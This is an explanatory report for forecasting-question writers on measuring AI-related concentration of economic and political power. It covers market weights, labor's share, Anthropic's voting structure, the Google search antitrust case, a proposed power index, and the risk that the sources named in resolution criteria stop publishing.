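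Adding Anthropic and SpaceX, two of the world's most important AI developers, could make the market look less concentrated. Suppose the index is worth $60 trillion and its top ten companies are worth $24 trillion, or 40%. Anthropic and SpaceX join with a combined value of $3.7 trillion and push two companies worth $1.5 trillion each out of the top ten. The top ten is now worth $24.7 trillion, but the index has grown to $63.7 trillion, so the top ten's weight drops to 39%.

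Share prices also cannot isolate an AI business inside a larger company. Investors valued SpaceX at $800 billion in 2025 and at $1.25 trillion after it merged with xAI in February 2026. It ended its first day of trading, in June, worth $2.1 trillion. That price covers rockets and satellite internet as well as AI, so a new launch contract could raise it as easily as a better AI model could. Some value is also counted twice, because Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and their prices should rise a little when Anthropic's does.

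Reports can disagree about the value of even a single listed company. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17. ABC News puts the company's value at that price at roughly $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion. The two valuations imply about 18.0 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. A question asking whether Anthropic would end the day above $1.5 trillion would have resolved Yes using the first valuation and No using the second.

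### How a price can halve while control stays the same

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, which may never arrive. In the simplest textbook formula, a company whose profits will grow steadily forever is worth:

value = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose an AI company expects a profit of $100 billion next year, investors require a return of 8%, and they expect profits to grow by 5.5% a year. The company is worth $100 billion / (0.08 − 0.055), or $4 trillion. If the rest of the stock market is worth $46 trillion, the company makes up 8% of the market's total value.

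Then a disappointing report leads investors to expect growth of only 2.8%. The company's value falls to 100 / 0.052, or about $1.92 trillion, and its share of the market falls to 4%. It still has the same chips, models and customers, and next year's profit is still $100 billion. Any government that depended on its systems before the report depends on them just as much afterward. But the answer to a question about whether the company would be more than 5% of the market has changed from Yes to No.

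Central banks have warned that AI share prices are sensitive in this way. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes current valuations as dependent on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's value rose from $1.5 trillion at the offer price to $2.01 trillion at the first trade, then fell to $1.75 trillion at the close.

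The main advantage of share prices is also that they reflect expectations about the future. They change every day, and investors who expect a company to dominate its market will pay more for its shares long before that dominance appears in government statistics. But investors pay only for profits they expect to keep, so a company that was certain to dominate AI might not be worth much if it was also certain to be heavily taxed or nationalized. Averaging a company's share of total stock-market value over a year would remove some of the noise, but not the effect of a bubble that lasted longer.

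### Labor's share of income

National income statistics change more slowly because they record income that people and companies have already received. The simplest measure divides employee compensation (pay plus benefits such as health insurance) by gross domestic income, the total income from production in a country. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), this share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 58% around 1970.

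Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) describes the fall below half as the first since records began in 1929. Its headline refers to GDP, which adds up spending, rather than to gross domestic income. The two totals should be equal in theory, but they come from different data and usually differ slightly. If GDP were 1% smaller than gross domestic income, workers' share of GDP would be 50.1% and the headline would be wrong.

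Only part of the remaining 50.4% of gross domestic income goes to capital. The rest includes sales taxes, tariffs, the earnings of self-employed people and depreciation (the value that buildings and equipment lose as they age). In an invented economy with a total income of 100, employees receive 50, self-employed people 8, and owners of capital 20 in profit, interest and rent. Depreciation is 16 and taxes on production are 6.

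| Measure of labor's share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation, gross income | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| With all self-employed earnings | 58 / 100 | 58% |
| Employee compensation, net of depreciation | 50 / 84 | 60% |
| Both adjustments | 58 / 84 | 69% |

If a company dismisses employees and hires them back as contractors at the same pay, only the first measure falls. Depreciation matters for AI because chips lose their value within a few years. If new data centers raise this economy's gross income by 5, but all of that only covers depreciation of the new chips, nobody becomes richer. Labor's share of gross income still falls from 50% to 48%, while its share of net income stays at 60%.

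The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes another measure of the labor share, which covers nonfarm businesses and estimates the labor income of the self-employed from what employees earn per hour. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 53.7% a quarter earlier and 63.9% in early 2000, and the lowest since the series began in 1947. Crosby took the 2000 figure from a 2017 BLS article, so later revisions may account for part of the apparent 11.1-point fall.

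The BLS share had fallen to about 57% by the early 2010s, so more than half of the fall happened about a decade before ChatGPT. A question author can use the old trend to choose a threshold. The share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would be around 49% at the end of 2035. "Will labor's share be below 50%?" could therefore resolve Yes even if AI had no effect. A threshold of 40% would require the share to fall about three times as fast as it has since 2000.

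### Why labor's share fell before modern AI

Economists disagree about what caused the earlier decline in labor's share of income. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in 2014 that computers and machines had become cheaper, so companies used more of them and fewer workers, and that this explained about half of the worldwide decline. AI could continue that process, but by their account it did not start it.

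David Autor and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2020: sales had shifted toward highly productive "superstar" companies, which spend a smaller share of their income on workers. Suppose company A pays 70% of its income to workers and company B pays 30%. If they earn the same income, labor's share is 50%. If B grows until it earns three-quarters of their combined income, labor's share falls to 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30%, or 40%, even though neither company has replaced any workers with machines. If this explanation is right, labor's share and stock-market concentration partly measure the same change, so requiring both to change adds less to a question than it seems to.

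Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers put more weight on workers' loss of bargaining power, especially as unions declined. Matthew Rognlie found that, after depreciation, housing accounted for much of the long-run rise in capital's share of income in rich countries. Higher housing rents have little to do with technology companies, and millions of ordinary families are among the owners who receive them.

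As Rognlie's finding suggests, capital's share shows how much income goes to owners but not how many owners there are, a problem that would remain even if economists agreed on the cause. A retired teacher's pension fund and a billionaire's stake both count as capital. If AI did all the work and every citizen owned an equal part of it, labor's share would be close to zero, but economic power would be widely spread. Labor income can also be concentrated, since it includes the pay of a few very highly paid AI researchers. A question about concentration therefore needs both labor's share and a measure of who owns capital, such as the share of wealth held by the richest 0.1%.

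### Owning Anthropic and controlling it

The people who own most of a company may have little say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | At most 49.9% of general votes |
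| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
| E | Other employees | No | A few matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None unless the law requires them |

The filing warns that public shareholders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. They could have an influence if the founders disagreed. If most founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

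The control Anthropic's founders have barely depends on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own about 9% of Anthropic if it has 18.0 billion shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F share. They would then own less than 0.2% of the company and still have 50.1% of general votes.

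Who controls Anthropic therefore depends on the test used. No small group owns most of the company, but seven founders have most of the general votes. The trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the directors. One of the trust's five seats was empty in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Control could then pass to the trust without anyone buying or selling an ordinary share.

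Control of Anthropic had already shifted once without a matching change in ownership. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the company's leaders had no extra voting power before it prepared to list. The new share that gives them extra votes carries no right to profits, so a measure of who owns Anthropic would not have shown the change.

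A question could instead be about votes, such as whether ten or fewer people control most of the votes at a leading AI company. But the answer was already Yes in 2026 because of both Anthropic and Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes. Such arrangements are common even among companies that pose no danger. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Voting control protects founders from their shareholders, but regulators, customers and competitors can still restrain the company. For a question about a rarer and more worrying event, the writer could require that the same ten people control companies that make up at least a fifth of the US stock market's value for five years in a row.

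## Is it AI or ordinary technology monopoly?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were dominant long before chatbots became popular, so many measures of concentration would be high today even without modern AI. A question about whether a few technology companies will control more than half of some market by 2030 could resolve Yes for reasons unrelated to AI. AI could even reduce concentration, since OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken much larger companies.

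### The Google search case

Google received 80% of US search queries in 2009 and 89.2% in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. It paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make Google the default search engine, and these payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. The US government and a group of states sued in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

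AI hardly came up in the first trial. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta recalls that no witness at that trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta came to see generative AI both as competition for Google and as a market that Google might dominate next.

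Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app as well as for search, to keep Google from extending its dominance to chatbots. He also widened the group of competitors entitled to some of Google's search data so that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could qualify. But he let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because AI companies had the money and technology to challenge Google. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome.

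The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, and last six years. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google did not have to share any data yet, because nobody had settled the license terms or decided who would qualify.

Google and the U.S. Department of Justice have both appealed. According to iClarified (2026), Google objects to helping AI companies that are already growing fast on their own. The department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in October, asks for a ban on the default payments. The department warns that "a competitive window may close" if Google can use its monopoly profits to suppress AI rivals. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9.

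The case also shows how a market's definition can hide AI's effect. Suppose people make 100 requests for information, 89 through Google's search engine and 11 through its rivals'. If chatbots then replace search engines for 40% of the requests in each group, Google is left with about 53 and its rivals with about 7, so Google still has 89% of the search market. A question about that share would resolve as if nothing had changed, although Google's search engine now handles just over half of all the requests.

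### Subtracting the old trend

One way to separate AI from earlier dominance is to extend the trend from before 2022 and subtract it from the current figure:

excess = actual share − (last baseline share + yearly trend × years since)

Suppose that four old technology companies earned 10% of a country's corporate profits in 2011, 14% in 2016, 16% in 2019, 22% in 2021, 18% in 2022 and 32% in 2026. Their share rose by 1.2 points a year from 2011 to 2021. At that rate it would have reached 28% in 2026, so the actual share was 4 points above the trend. But from 2019 to 2021 the share rose by 3 points a year, and at that rate it would have reached 37%. With that baseline, AI seems to have lowered the companies' share by 5 points.

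| Baseline starts in | Excess in 2026, baseline ends in 2021 | Excess in 2026, baseline ends in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4 points | 11 points |
| 2016 | 2 points | 11 points |
| 2019 | −5 points | 11 points |

Moving the end of the baseline by one year matters even more than moving the start. Real data have the same problem, since the weight of the S&P 500's ten largest companies also dipped in 2022. A question writer should specify the baseline years in the criteria, and could require the excess to pass a threshold under several baselines. In this example, a question requiring at least 5 points under all six baselines would resolve No.

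A straight-line projection also fits market shares poorly, because they can't exceed 100%. Google's share of search rose by about 0.84 points a year from 2009 to 2020. At that pace it would reach 94% in 2026 and pass 100% in 2033. If the share were still 89% in 2026, subtracting the projected share from the actual one would make it look as if AI had lowered Google's share by 5 points, when Google might have had little room left to grow.

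Even a well-measured excess includes the effects of everything else that changed after the baseline ended, such as interest rates. Courts face a similar difficulty. Google argues that Judge Mehta should have worked out how much ground its rivals would have gained without its illegal contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that the law doesn't require this, and that Google's own expert said nobody would produce such a comparison in this case or in most others. A judge can order a reasonable remedy without that kind of estimate, but a question about how much concentration AI has caused needs one to resolve.

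### AI markets, comparisons and mechanisms

An author can avoid the baseline by measuring only markets that modern AI created. Google estimated that in late March 2025 ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI over 200 million, Gemini 140 million, and Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity 155 million between them. ChatGPT's share of these queries was about 71%, and the HHI was about 5,250, nearly three times the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. OpenAI had no older monopoly on which to build this lead, although Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company.

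The boundary of an AI market is hard to draw because established technology companies are adding AI to their existing products. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages, reach 1.5 billion users. If a billion daily searches with these summaries were counted as chatbot queries, Google's share would rise from 8% to 42% and the HHI would fall to about 3,840. The measure would then again include Google's older dominance in search.

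Another option is to compare companies that lead in AI with similar companies that don't. Apple is a natural comparison for Google, because it is also a giant but plans to use Google's Gemini models for parts of Siri. If Apple's share of corporate profits grew as fast as Google's, that would count against AI as the explanation for Google's growth. But Apple also gains from AI when it sells phones that run it, so it isn't a clean control. Microsoft is hard to place in either group, because it sells access to OpenAI's models but its own best model trails far behind.

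The comparison can also confuse cause and effect, because a company may lead in AI thanks to its earlier dominance. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* (2026) describes a court filing in which two technology policy specialists, Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, argue that Google's search monopoly paid for its AI. If they are right, part of what looks like an effect of AI is an effect of the monopoly.

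The most direct evidence that this is more than an ordinary technology monopoly would come from a mechanism that only AI can supply. Search engines already had a powerful feedback loop, in which more users provided more data, which improved the results and brought in more users and advertising money. AI could add a loop that doesn't depend on users, in which a developer's models help its researchers build better models. One sign of this would be a developer pulling further ahead while its shares of users, chips and investment stayed the same. The older loop couldn't explain that, but better researchers could, so an investigator would also need to know how much of the research the models did. Most of that evidence comes from the developers themselves.

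### Signs of entrenchment

A share like ChatGPT's 71% shows concentration, but it is a sign of entrenchment only if people, rivals and courts can't easily reduce it. Five signs can help to tell the two apart:

| Sign | Google in US search | AI models, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable ranks over years | Yes, Google stayed first for over a decade | No, the lead changed hands repeatedly from 2024 |
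| Failed entry | Yes, the search company Neeva gave up | Little, Grok and DeepSeek quickly joined the top ten |
| High switching costs | Yes, few people change the default | Unclear |
| Exclusive supply deals | Yes, they covered half of US queries | Partly, developers depend on a few suppliers |
| Influence over the rules | Unclear | Unclear |

Better technology doesn't always make a market more competitive. Neeva built its search engine on AI, but it couldn't reach enough users without default placement and left the market. Microsoft also added AI to Bing and believed it had closed the gap in quality on desktop computers, but to Mehta's knowledge, Bing gained no market share as a result.

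Switching costs can include obstacles other than money. Users can change their default search engine in the settings, but many don't know they have one. A study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, which Mehta cites, estimated that making Bing the default on desktop browsers would greatly reduce Google's share, partly because inattentive users would stay with Bing even if they preferred Google. It estimated that giving Bing Google's data would shift only about 1% of the market. For chatbots, one possible question is what fraction of users change their main provider in a year. A low figure could reflect either switching costs or satisfaction with the current provider.

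Influence over the rules is the hardest sign to measure. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up major technology companies. These failures show that such companies are hard to break up, but judges may have had good legal reasons for their decisions. Lobbying spending is easier to count, but a company can spend heavily and lose. A better question might be whether a regulator adopts a rule that a named company proposed and most of its competitors opposed.

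### Is AI entrenching the old giants or unsettling them?

The case that AI is threatening the dominant technology companies is strongest for the models themselves. Google had far more money, data and chips than OpenAI, yet OpenAI built the most popular chatbot. Mehta found in 2025 that Google's models had no distinct advantage over others, and industry witnesses described the fiercest competition they had ever seen. Some of them worked for Google, which had an interest in persuading the judge that it faced strong rivals, but later changes of leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index support their description.

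The newcomers still depend on the companies they overtook. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from the old giants and have accepted billions of dollars from them. Google also refused OpenAI's request for a partnership to base ChatGPT's answers on Google's search results. ChatGPT grew quickly anyway, but losing access to chips would be much more serious. On this reading, everyone else still needs the old giants, even though AI has changed which companies have the best models.

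The evidence from search is mixed too. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of AI chatbots. Apple had a reason to portray Google as facing competition, because Google had paid it an estimated $20 billion in 2022 for default placement. Google's US queries, however, rose by 1.5% to 2% after it introduced AI Overviews. Both reports can be true if people search less in Safari and more elsewhere.

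AI may therefore be disrupting the market for models while entrenching the owners of chips and data centers, and a single measure of "the AI industry" would hide this difference. A question writer could ask whether Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta will hold a majority of the votes at OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2031. A Yes would support the view that AI is entrenching established technology companies, but a No would be weaker evidence against it, because a company can depend on its suppliers without being owned by them.

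### The AI Power Disparity Index

A measure designed for AI might capture this kind of dependence better than market shares do. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed one in 2025. They treat power as a relationship, in which one actor gets another to act as the first one wants. Their index would describe each relationship by six components. Here they are for an invented cloud company, A, that rents chips to an AI developer, B:

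| Component | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | The resources A can draw on | A's chips |
| Means | How A uses them | A threatens not to renew the contract |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | B's choice of customers |
| Degree | How much A changes the chance of an action | B's chance of dropping a customer rises from 10% to 60% |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to exert influence | The rent A would lose |
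| Cost to B | What B stands to lose | The expense of moving to another supplier |

Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each group can have power over each of the other three, which makes 12 relationships and 72 components to assess. They suggest that the final index could split the technology sector into ten actors, which would raise the total to 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 components.

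They recommend settling the details with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, repeating this until the answers stabilize. Anonymity matters because a small charity's representative might hesitate to contradict a large technology company's. The experts would have to choose the indicators and data sources, decide how to handle missing data, and recommend who should publish the index and how often.

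Until someone makes those choices, the index can't serve as a resolution source. Its components also need work. The paper's text defines the cost to B as the cost of complying with A's demands, but a caption defines it as the cost of refusing. This reverses the meaning of a high score, because a high cost of refusing makes B more dependent on A, while a high cost of complying makes B less likely to obey.

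Kim and colleagues also warn against reducing power to a single number, though they don't rule out adding components together. A yes-or-no question would need either an agreed total or a threshold for one component. Kim and colleagues don't propose a level at which power becomes excessive, and they consider some inequality desirable, such as a government's greater power to make laws. Even after the scores are published, forecasters would need several editions to learn how much they normally vary.

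The index would not by itself separate AI from ordinary monopoly either. It would count a technology company's money as a base of power whether it came from AI or search advertising. If Google's advertising profits doubled while its AI business did not grow, Google's score could still rise. The publisher could reduce this problem by reporting AI-specific resources separately, but it would still have to decide how to classify a data center built with search profits and rented to an AI developer.

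## When a source loses its funding, stops or changes hands

A question about a country's democracy score for 2040 needs a source that still exists in 2041, which isn't guaranteed. Since 2020, a major democracy index has stopped its yearly updates, the World Bank has ended a well-known ranking of countries, and Freedom House has lost most of its programs.

### Polity, Freedom House and Doing Business

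Polity was once a standard measure of democracy. From 1994 to 2020 the US government paid for it through the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that tried to predict state collapse. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, reports that the money ended on February 29, 2020, after a consultant to the task force built an algorithm that produced Polity scores. The task force could have used new scores to check the algorithm's output, so the center is holding back updates until it finds other funding.

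The full dataset stops at 2018, but the center still posts occasional scores for the United States, including one in January 2025. An administrator might be able to use these to resolve a question about the US Polity score, but would have no source for a question about France's.

Freedom House depended on the US government even more heavily. The journalist Laurie Chen reported that government grants came to $80 million in 2024, or 88% of its revenue. An executive order froze US foreign aid on January 20, 2025. Freedom House eventually lost more than 80% of its programs and laid off a large part of its staff. Many of those programs helped activists in danger and had nothing to do with ratings, and the effect on its publications varied widely:

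| Publication | Effect of the freeze |
|---|---|
| Freedom in the World | No government money to lose, but less general funding, fewer staff and many shorter country reports |
| Freedom on the Net (internet freedom in 72 countries) | Lost half its yearly budget |
| Nations in Transit (Central and Eastern Europe and Eurasia) | Lost all its funding and stopped production |
| China Dissent Monitor (a database of protests) | Went offline for several months, then returned with donors' money |

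Freedom House published both Freedom in the World and Nations in Transit. A question about Freedom in the World would have resolved normally, since the next edition came out in March 2026 as usual, but a question about a country's next score in Nations in Transit would have had no new score to resolve on. The China Dissent Monitor, also from Freedom House, came back in June 2025 with only enough money to run for another 60 days (Freedom House, 2025).

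The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there. The bank paused the report in August 2020 because of irregular changes to the data in the 2018 and 2020 editions (World Bank, 2020), and discontinued it in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). A law firm's investigation found that the bank's leaders had put "undue pressure" on staff to improve China's rank in the 2018 edition (Shalal and Lawder, 2021). Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, rejected the findings.

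The 2018 edition came out in October 2017, so the altered figures stood for almost three years before the bank paused the report. Any question about China's rank in that edition would have been resolved using those figures. A clause about missing reports would not have helped, because the bank had published the report.

### Who pays for V-Dem, the EIU and Epoch

*Organization and Management* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) names two main supporters of V-Dem. The Swedish Research Council funds part of it through Demscore, a group of Swedish social science databases, and the University of Gothenburg has paid a substantial share from the start. Another Demscore member, the historical archive H-DATA, finished its work at the end of 2024, but its data are still available. The V-Dem Institute's *Funders* page states that the institute works only with funders who respect its independence.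 This policy protects its methods, but the institute could still lose funding.

V-Dem also has a new director, Steven Wilson, who had long been its chief technical officer and took over on February 1, 2026. Wilson told V-Dem that his first priority was to keep doing what the project had done for nearly two decades. Staffan Lindberg, who led the institute from 2012 until 2025, is still one of the five principal investigators, who together form V-Dem's highest decision-making body.

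Marquardt and colleagues count 14 staff at the V-Dem Institute in August 2025, and Pemstein and colleagues count 11 in March 2026. Neither paper explains the difference, which could reflect normal turnover, the end of a project or a different way of counting. Version 16 of the dataset came out on schedule, and the difference in staff numbers is not evidence that V-Dem is in trouble.

The EIU is a commercial publisher, so its index will last only as long as its owner thinks it is worth the cost. When ABC closed the polling site FiveThirtyEight in March 2025, for example, the site's public polling databases shut down too, although *The New York Times* and other news outlets had relied on them (Owen, 2025). The site's old articles stayed online for a while, but its founder, Nate Silver, later described trying to open one and landing on ABC News's home page instead (*Disney erased FiveThirtyEight*).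 Question writers should therefore save a copy of any past figure that their criteria depend on.

Epoch AI relies mainly on donations. It raised over $10 million in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), and its *Funders* page lists $8.5 million from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, in April of that year. Coefficient Giving gave another $26 million in 2026, most of it in October. Epoch's funding is therefore fairly safe for the near future but depends on one donor's priorities. Epoch also relies on what companies disclose, so if OpenAI stopped reporting its data-center capacity, Epoch could be unable to say much about OpenAI's chips even with plenty of money.

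### The arithmetic of survival

If a source has the same chance of ending every year, its chance of lasting is:

chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − yearly chance of ending)ⁿ

A source with a 3% chance of closing each year has a 65% chance (0.97¹⁴) of lasting the 14 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040. If the yearly risk is 1%, that chance rises to 87%, and if it is 5%, it falls to 49%. The forecasting platform also has to last. If it has the same 3% yearly risk of closing, and the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both survive is 43%.

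The 3% is a guess, but the recent record is consistent with it. In the almost 11 years since V-Dem released its first full dataset in January 2016, V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU have all kept publishing, while Polity lost its funding after about four years. That is one failure in roughly 37 combined years of publishing, or 2.7% a year. But one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 15% a year, so a source's chance of lasting 14 years could be anywhere from 10% to 99%.

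A second source helps a lot if the two fail independently. At a yearly risk of 3%, each has a 35% chance of ending within 14 years, so the chance of losing both is 0.35 × 0.35, or 12%. But one political event could end both, so the table splits the yearly risk into a part that the two sources share and a part that each faces alone.

| Shared yearly risk | Separate yearly risk | A given source lasts 14 years | At least one of two lasts |
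|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 65% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 65% | 82% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| 3% | 0% | 65% | 65% |

The second source adds nothing in the last row, so question writers should check who pays for a fallback before they name it. Polity and Nations in Transit would have been a poor pair because both lost US government money within five years. V-Dem and the EIU are a better pair because their funding sources, Swedish research grants and a British publisher's budget, are largely unrelated.

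### Clauses for a missing report

The simplest clause annuls the question, which Manifold calls resolving N/A. Manifold's *USA's 2025 Economist Democracy Index score?* resolves N/A if the EIU has not published its 2025 report by June 30, 2026. The EIU published it on April 7. If it had come out on July 1, the question would have resolved N/A even though the score existed. Manifold's *In what years will the EIU rate the U.S. as a full democracy?* treats each year separately, so one missing report annuls only that year. But it sets no deadline, so traders could argue about whether a report was late or had been cancelled.

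When a named source is unavailable, Metaculus may use a "functionally equivalent" one instead of annulling the question, unless the criteria forbid it. It still annulled a question about the price of ransomware kits in 2022. Microsoft still published the report that the question relied on, but without the price data, and a search for another source found nothing.

Some markets use the last available value. Polymarket has done this for markets on Donald Trump's approval rating, using the most recent earlier figure if there is none for the final day by noon on the third day afterward. This works well for a number that changes little from day to day, but badly for a yearly index that has stopped. Suppose someone had asked whether Polity would rate the United States a democracy for 2020, with the last value in the dataset as the fallback. That value, for 2018, was above Polity's threshold for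 a democracy, so the question would have resolved Yes. The center that produces Polity later put the country below the threshold at the end of 2020.

Naming "the successor" is risky because there may be none, or several. After FiveThirtyEight closed, its founder, Nate Silver, had a newsletter, but under a different name. The Bush Center (2022) said the planned replacement for Doing Business would put less emphasis on ranking countries, so a question about a country's rank might not have carried over. It is safer to name a specific existing publication and state the score that would count as a Yes.

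A question's author can also appoint a judge. The Manifold question *Will the country ranked #1 in The Economist's 2025 Democracy Index have a directly elected head of state?* lets the site's moderators resolve it, but only by the procedure it already sets out. This helps if the author has left the site, but not if the index has stopped. For a question that resolves in 2041, the criteria should allow the judge to use other evidence. They should also name an office or a method of appointment, because anyone named today may have retired by then.

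The trigger for a fallback matters as much as the fallback. Accrue's *Trump approval rating on May 16?* has a clause for a source that becomes "permanently unavailable". Polity might never meet that test, since the center calls its updates "embargoed and/or delayed". The China Dissent Monitor came back after months offline. A trigger based on a set date is much easier to check.

The criteria should also name the part of a project most likely to last. V-Dem's annual Democracy Report carries a disclaimer that it is not an official position of the project, so Nord and colleagues, or their successors, could stop writing it while the dataset continued.

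For a question about whether a country will be an autocracy in 2040, the criteria might read:

> The question resolves according to the country's regime category for 2040 (v2x_regime) in the first V-Dem dataset version that includes that year. If V-Dem has not released that version by December 31, 2041, the question resolves Yes if the EIU's Democracy Index for 2040 classes the country as a hybrid or authoritarian regime, and No if it classes it as a democracy. If the EIU has not published that index by the same date, Metaculus appoints a three-person panel to apply the definitions in V-Dem's version 16 codebook, using any public evidence. Metaculus annuls the question only if it cannot form a panel or the panel cannot reach a majority.

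Forecasters would still have to allow for countries that the two indices class differently, such as India.

### The outcomes that nobody scores

Annulling a question when its source disappears biases forecasts if the concentration of power itself makes sources stop, but not if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose there are 100 questions, each about whether a small group will seize power in some country, and it happens in 20 cases. If the source disappears in 12 of those 20 cases and in 8 of the other 80, annulment leaves 80 questions, of which 8 resolve yes. The rate of seizures among the resolved questions is then 10%, when the true rate is 20%.

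| | Takeover | No takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Annulled | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Takeovers make up 20% of all the cases but only 10% of the scored ones. A forecaster therefore gets the best score by forecasting 10%, and that forecast will look perfectly calibrated. A reader who takes it as the chance of a takeover will underestimate that chance by half. If the source disappeared in 18 of the 20 takeovers, the best-scoring forecast would be below 3%.

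The size of this bias depends on where the source is. V-Dem is based in Sweden and already rates many closed autocracies, so a coup in one more country would probably not stop it. The risk is greater for Freedom House's score for the United States, because the organization is based in Washington. It is also greater for Epoch's estimates, because a developer that pulled far ahead might stop disclosing anything useful.

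The 2025 freeze covered all US foreign aid, so it is not evidence that the government wanted to suppress Freedom House's ratings. But any event that both weakens democracy and cuts a source's funding will remove bad outcomes from the record, even if nobody intends it to. A captured source would be worse than a missing one. If officials in control of a country could raise its democracy score, as the investigators say the World Bank's leaders raised China's rank, the question would resolve No and nobody would know that anything was wrong.

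Counting a missing report as a Yes overcorrects. In the example, 28 of the 100 questions would then resolve Yes, including eight where the source had merely run out of money. A better remedy is to ask a second question about the source itself, such as "Will V-Dem publish an LDI score for 2040 by the end of 2041?", which an administrator can nearly always answer. If forecasters give a 10% chance of a takeover on the main question and a 20% chance that the source will be gone, a reader can calculate lower and upper limits for the true chance of a takeover. The lower limit is 10% of the 80% chance that the source survives, or 8%. The upper limit adds the 20% chance that the source is gone, which makes 28%.
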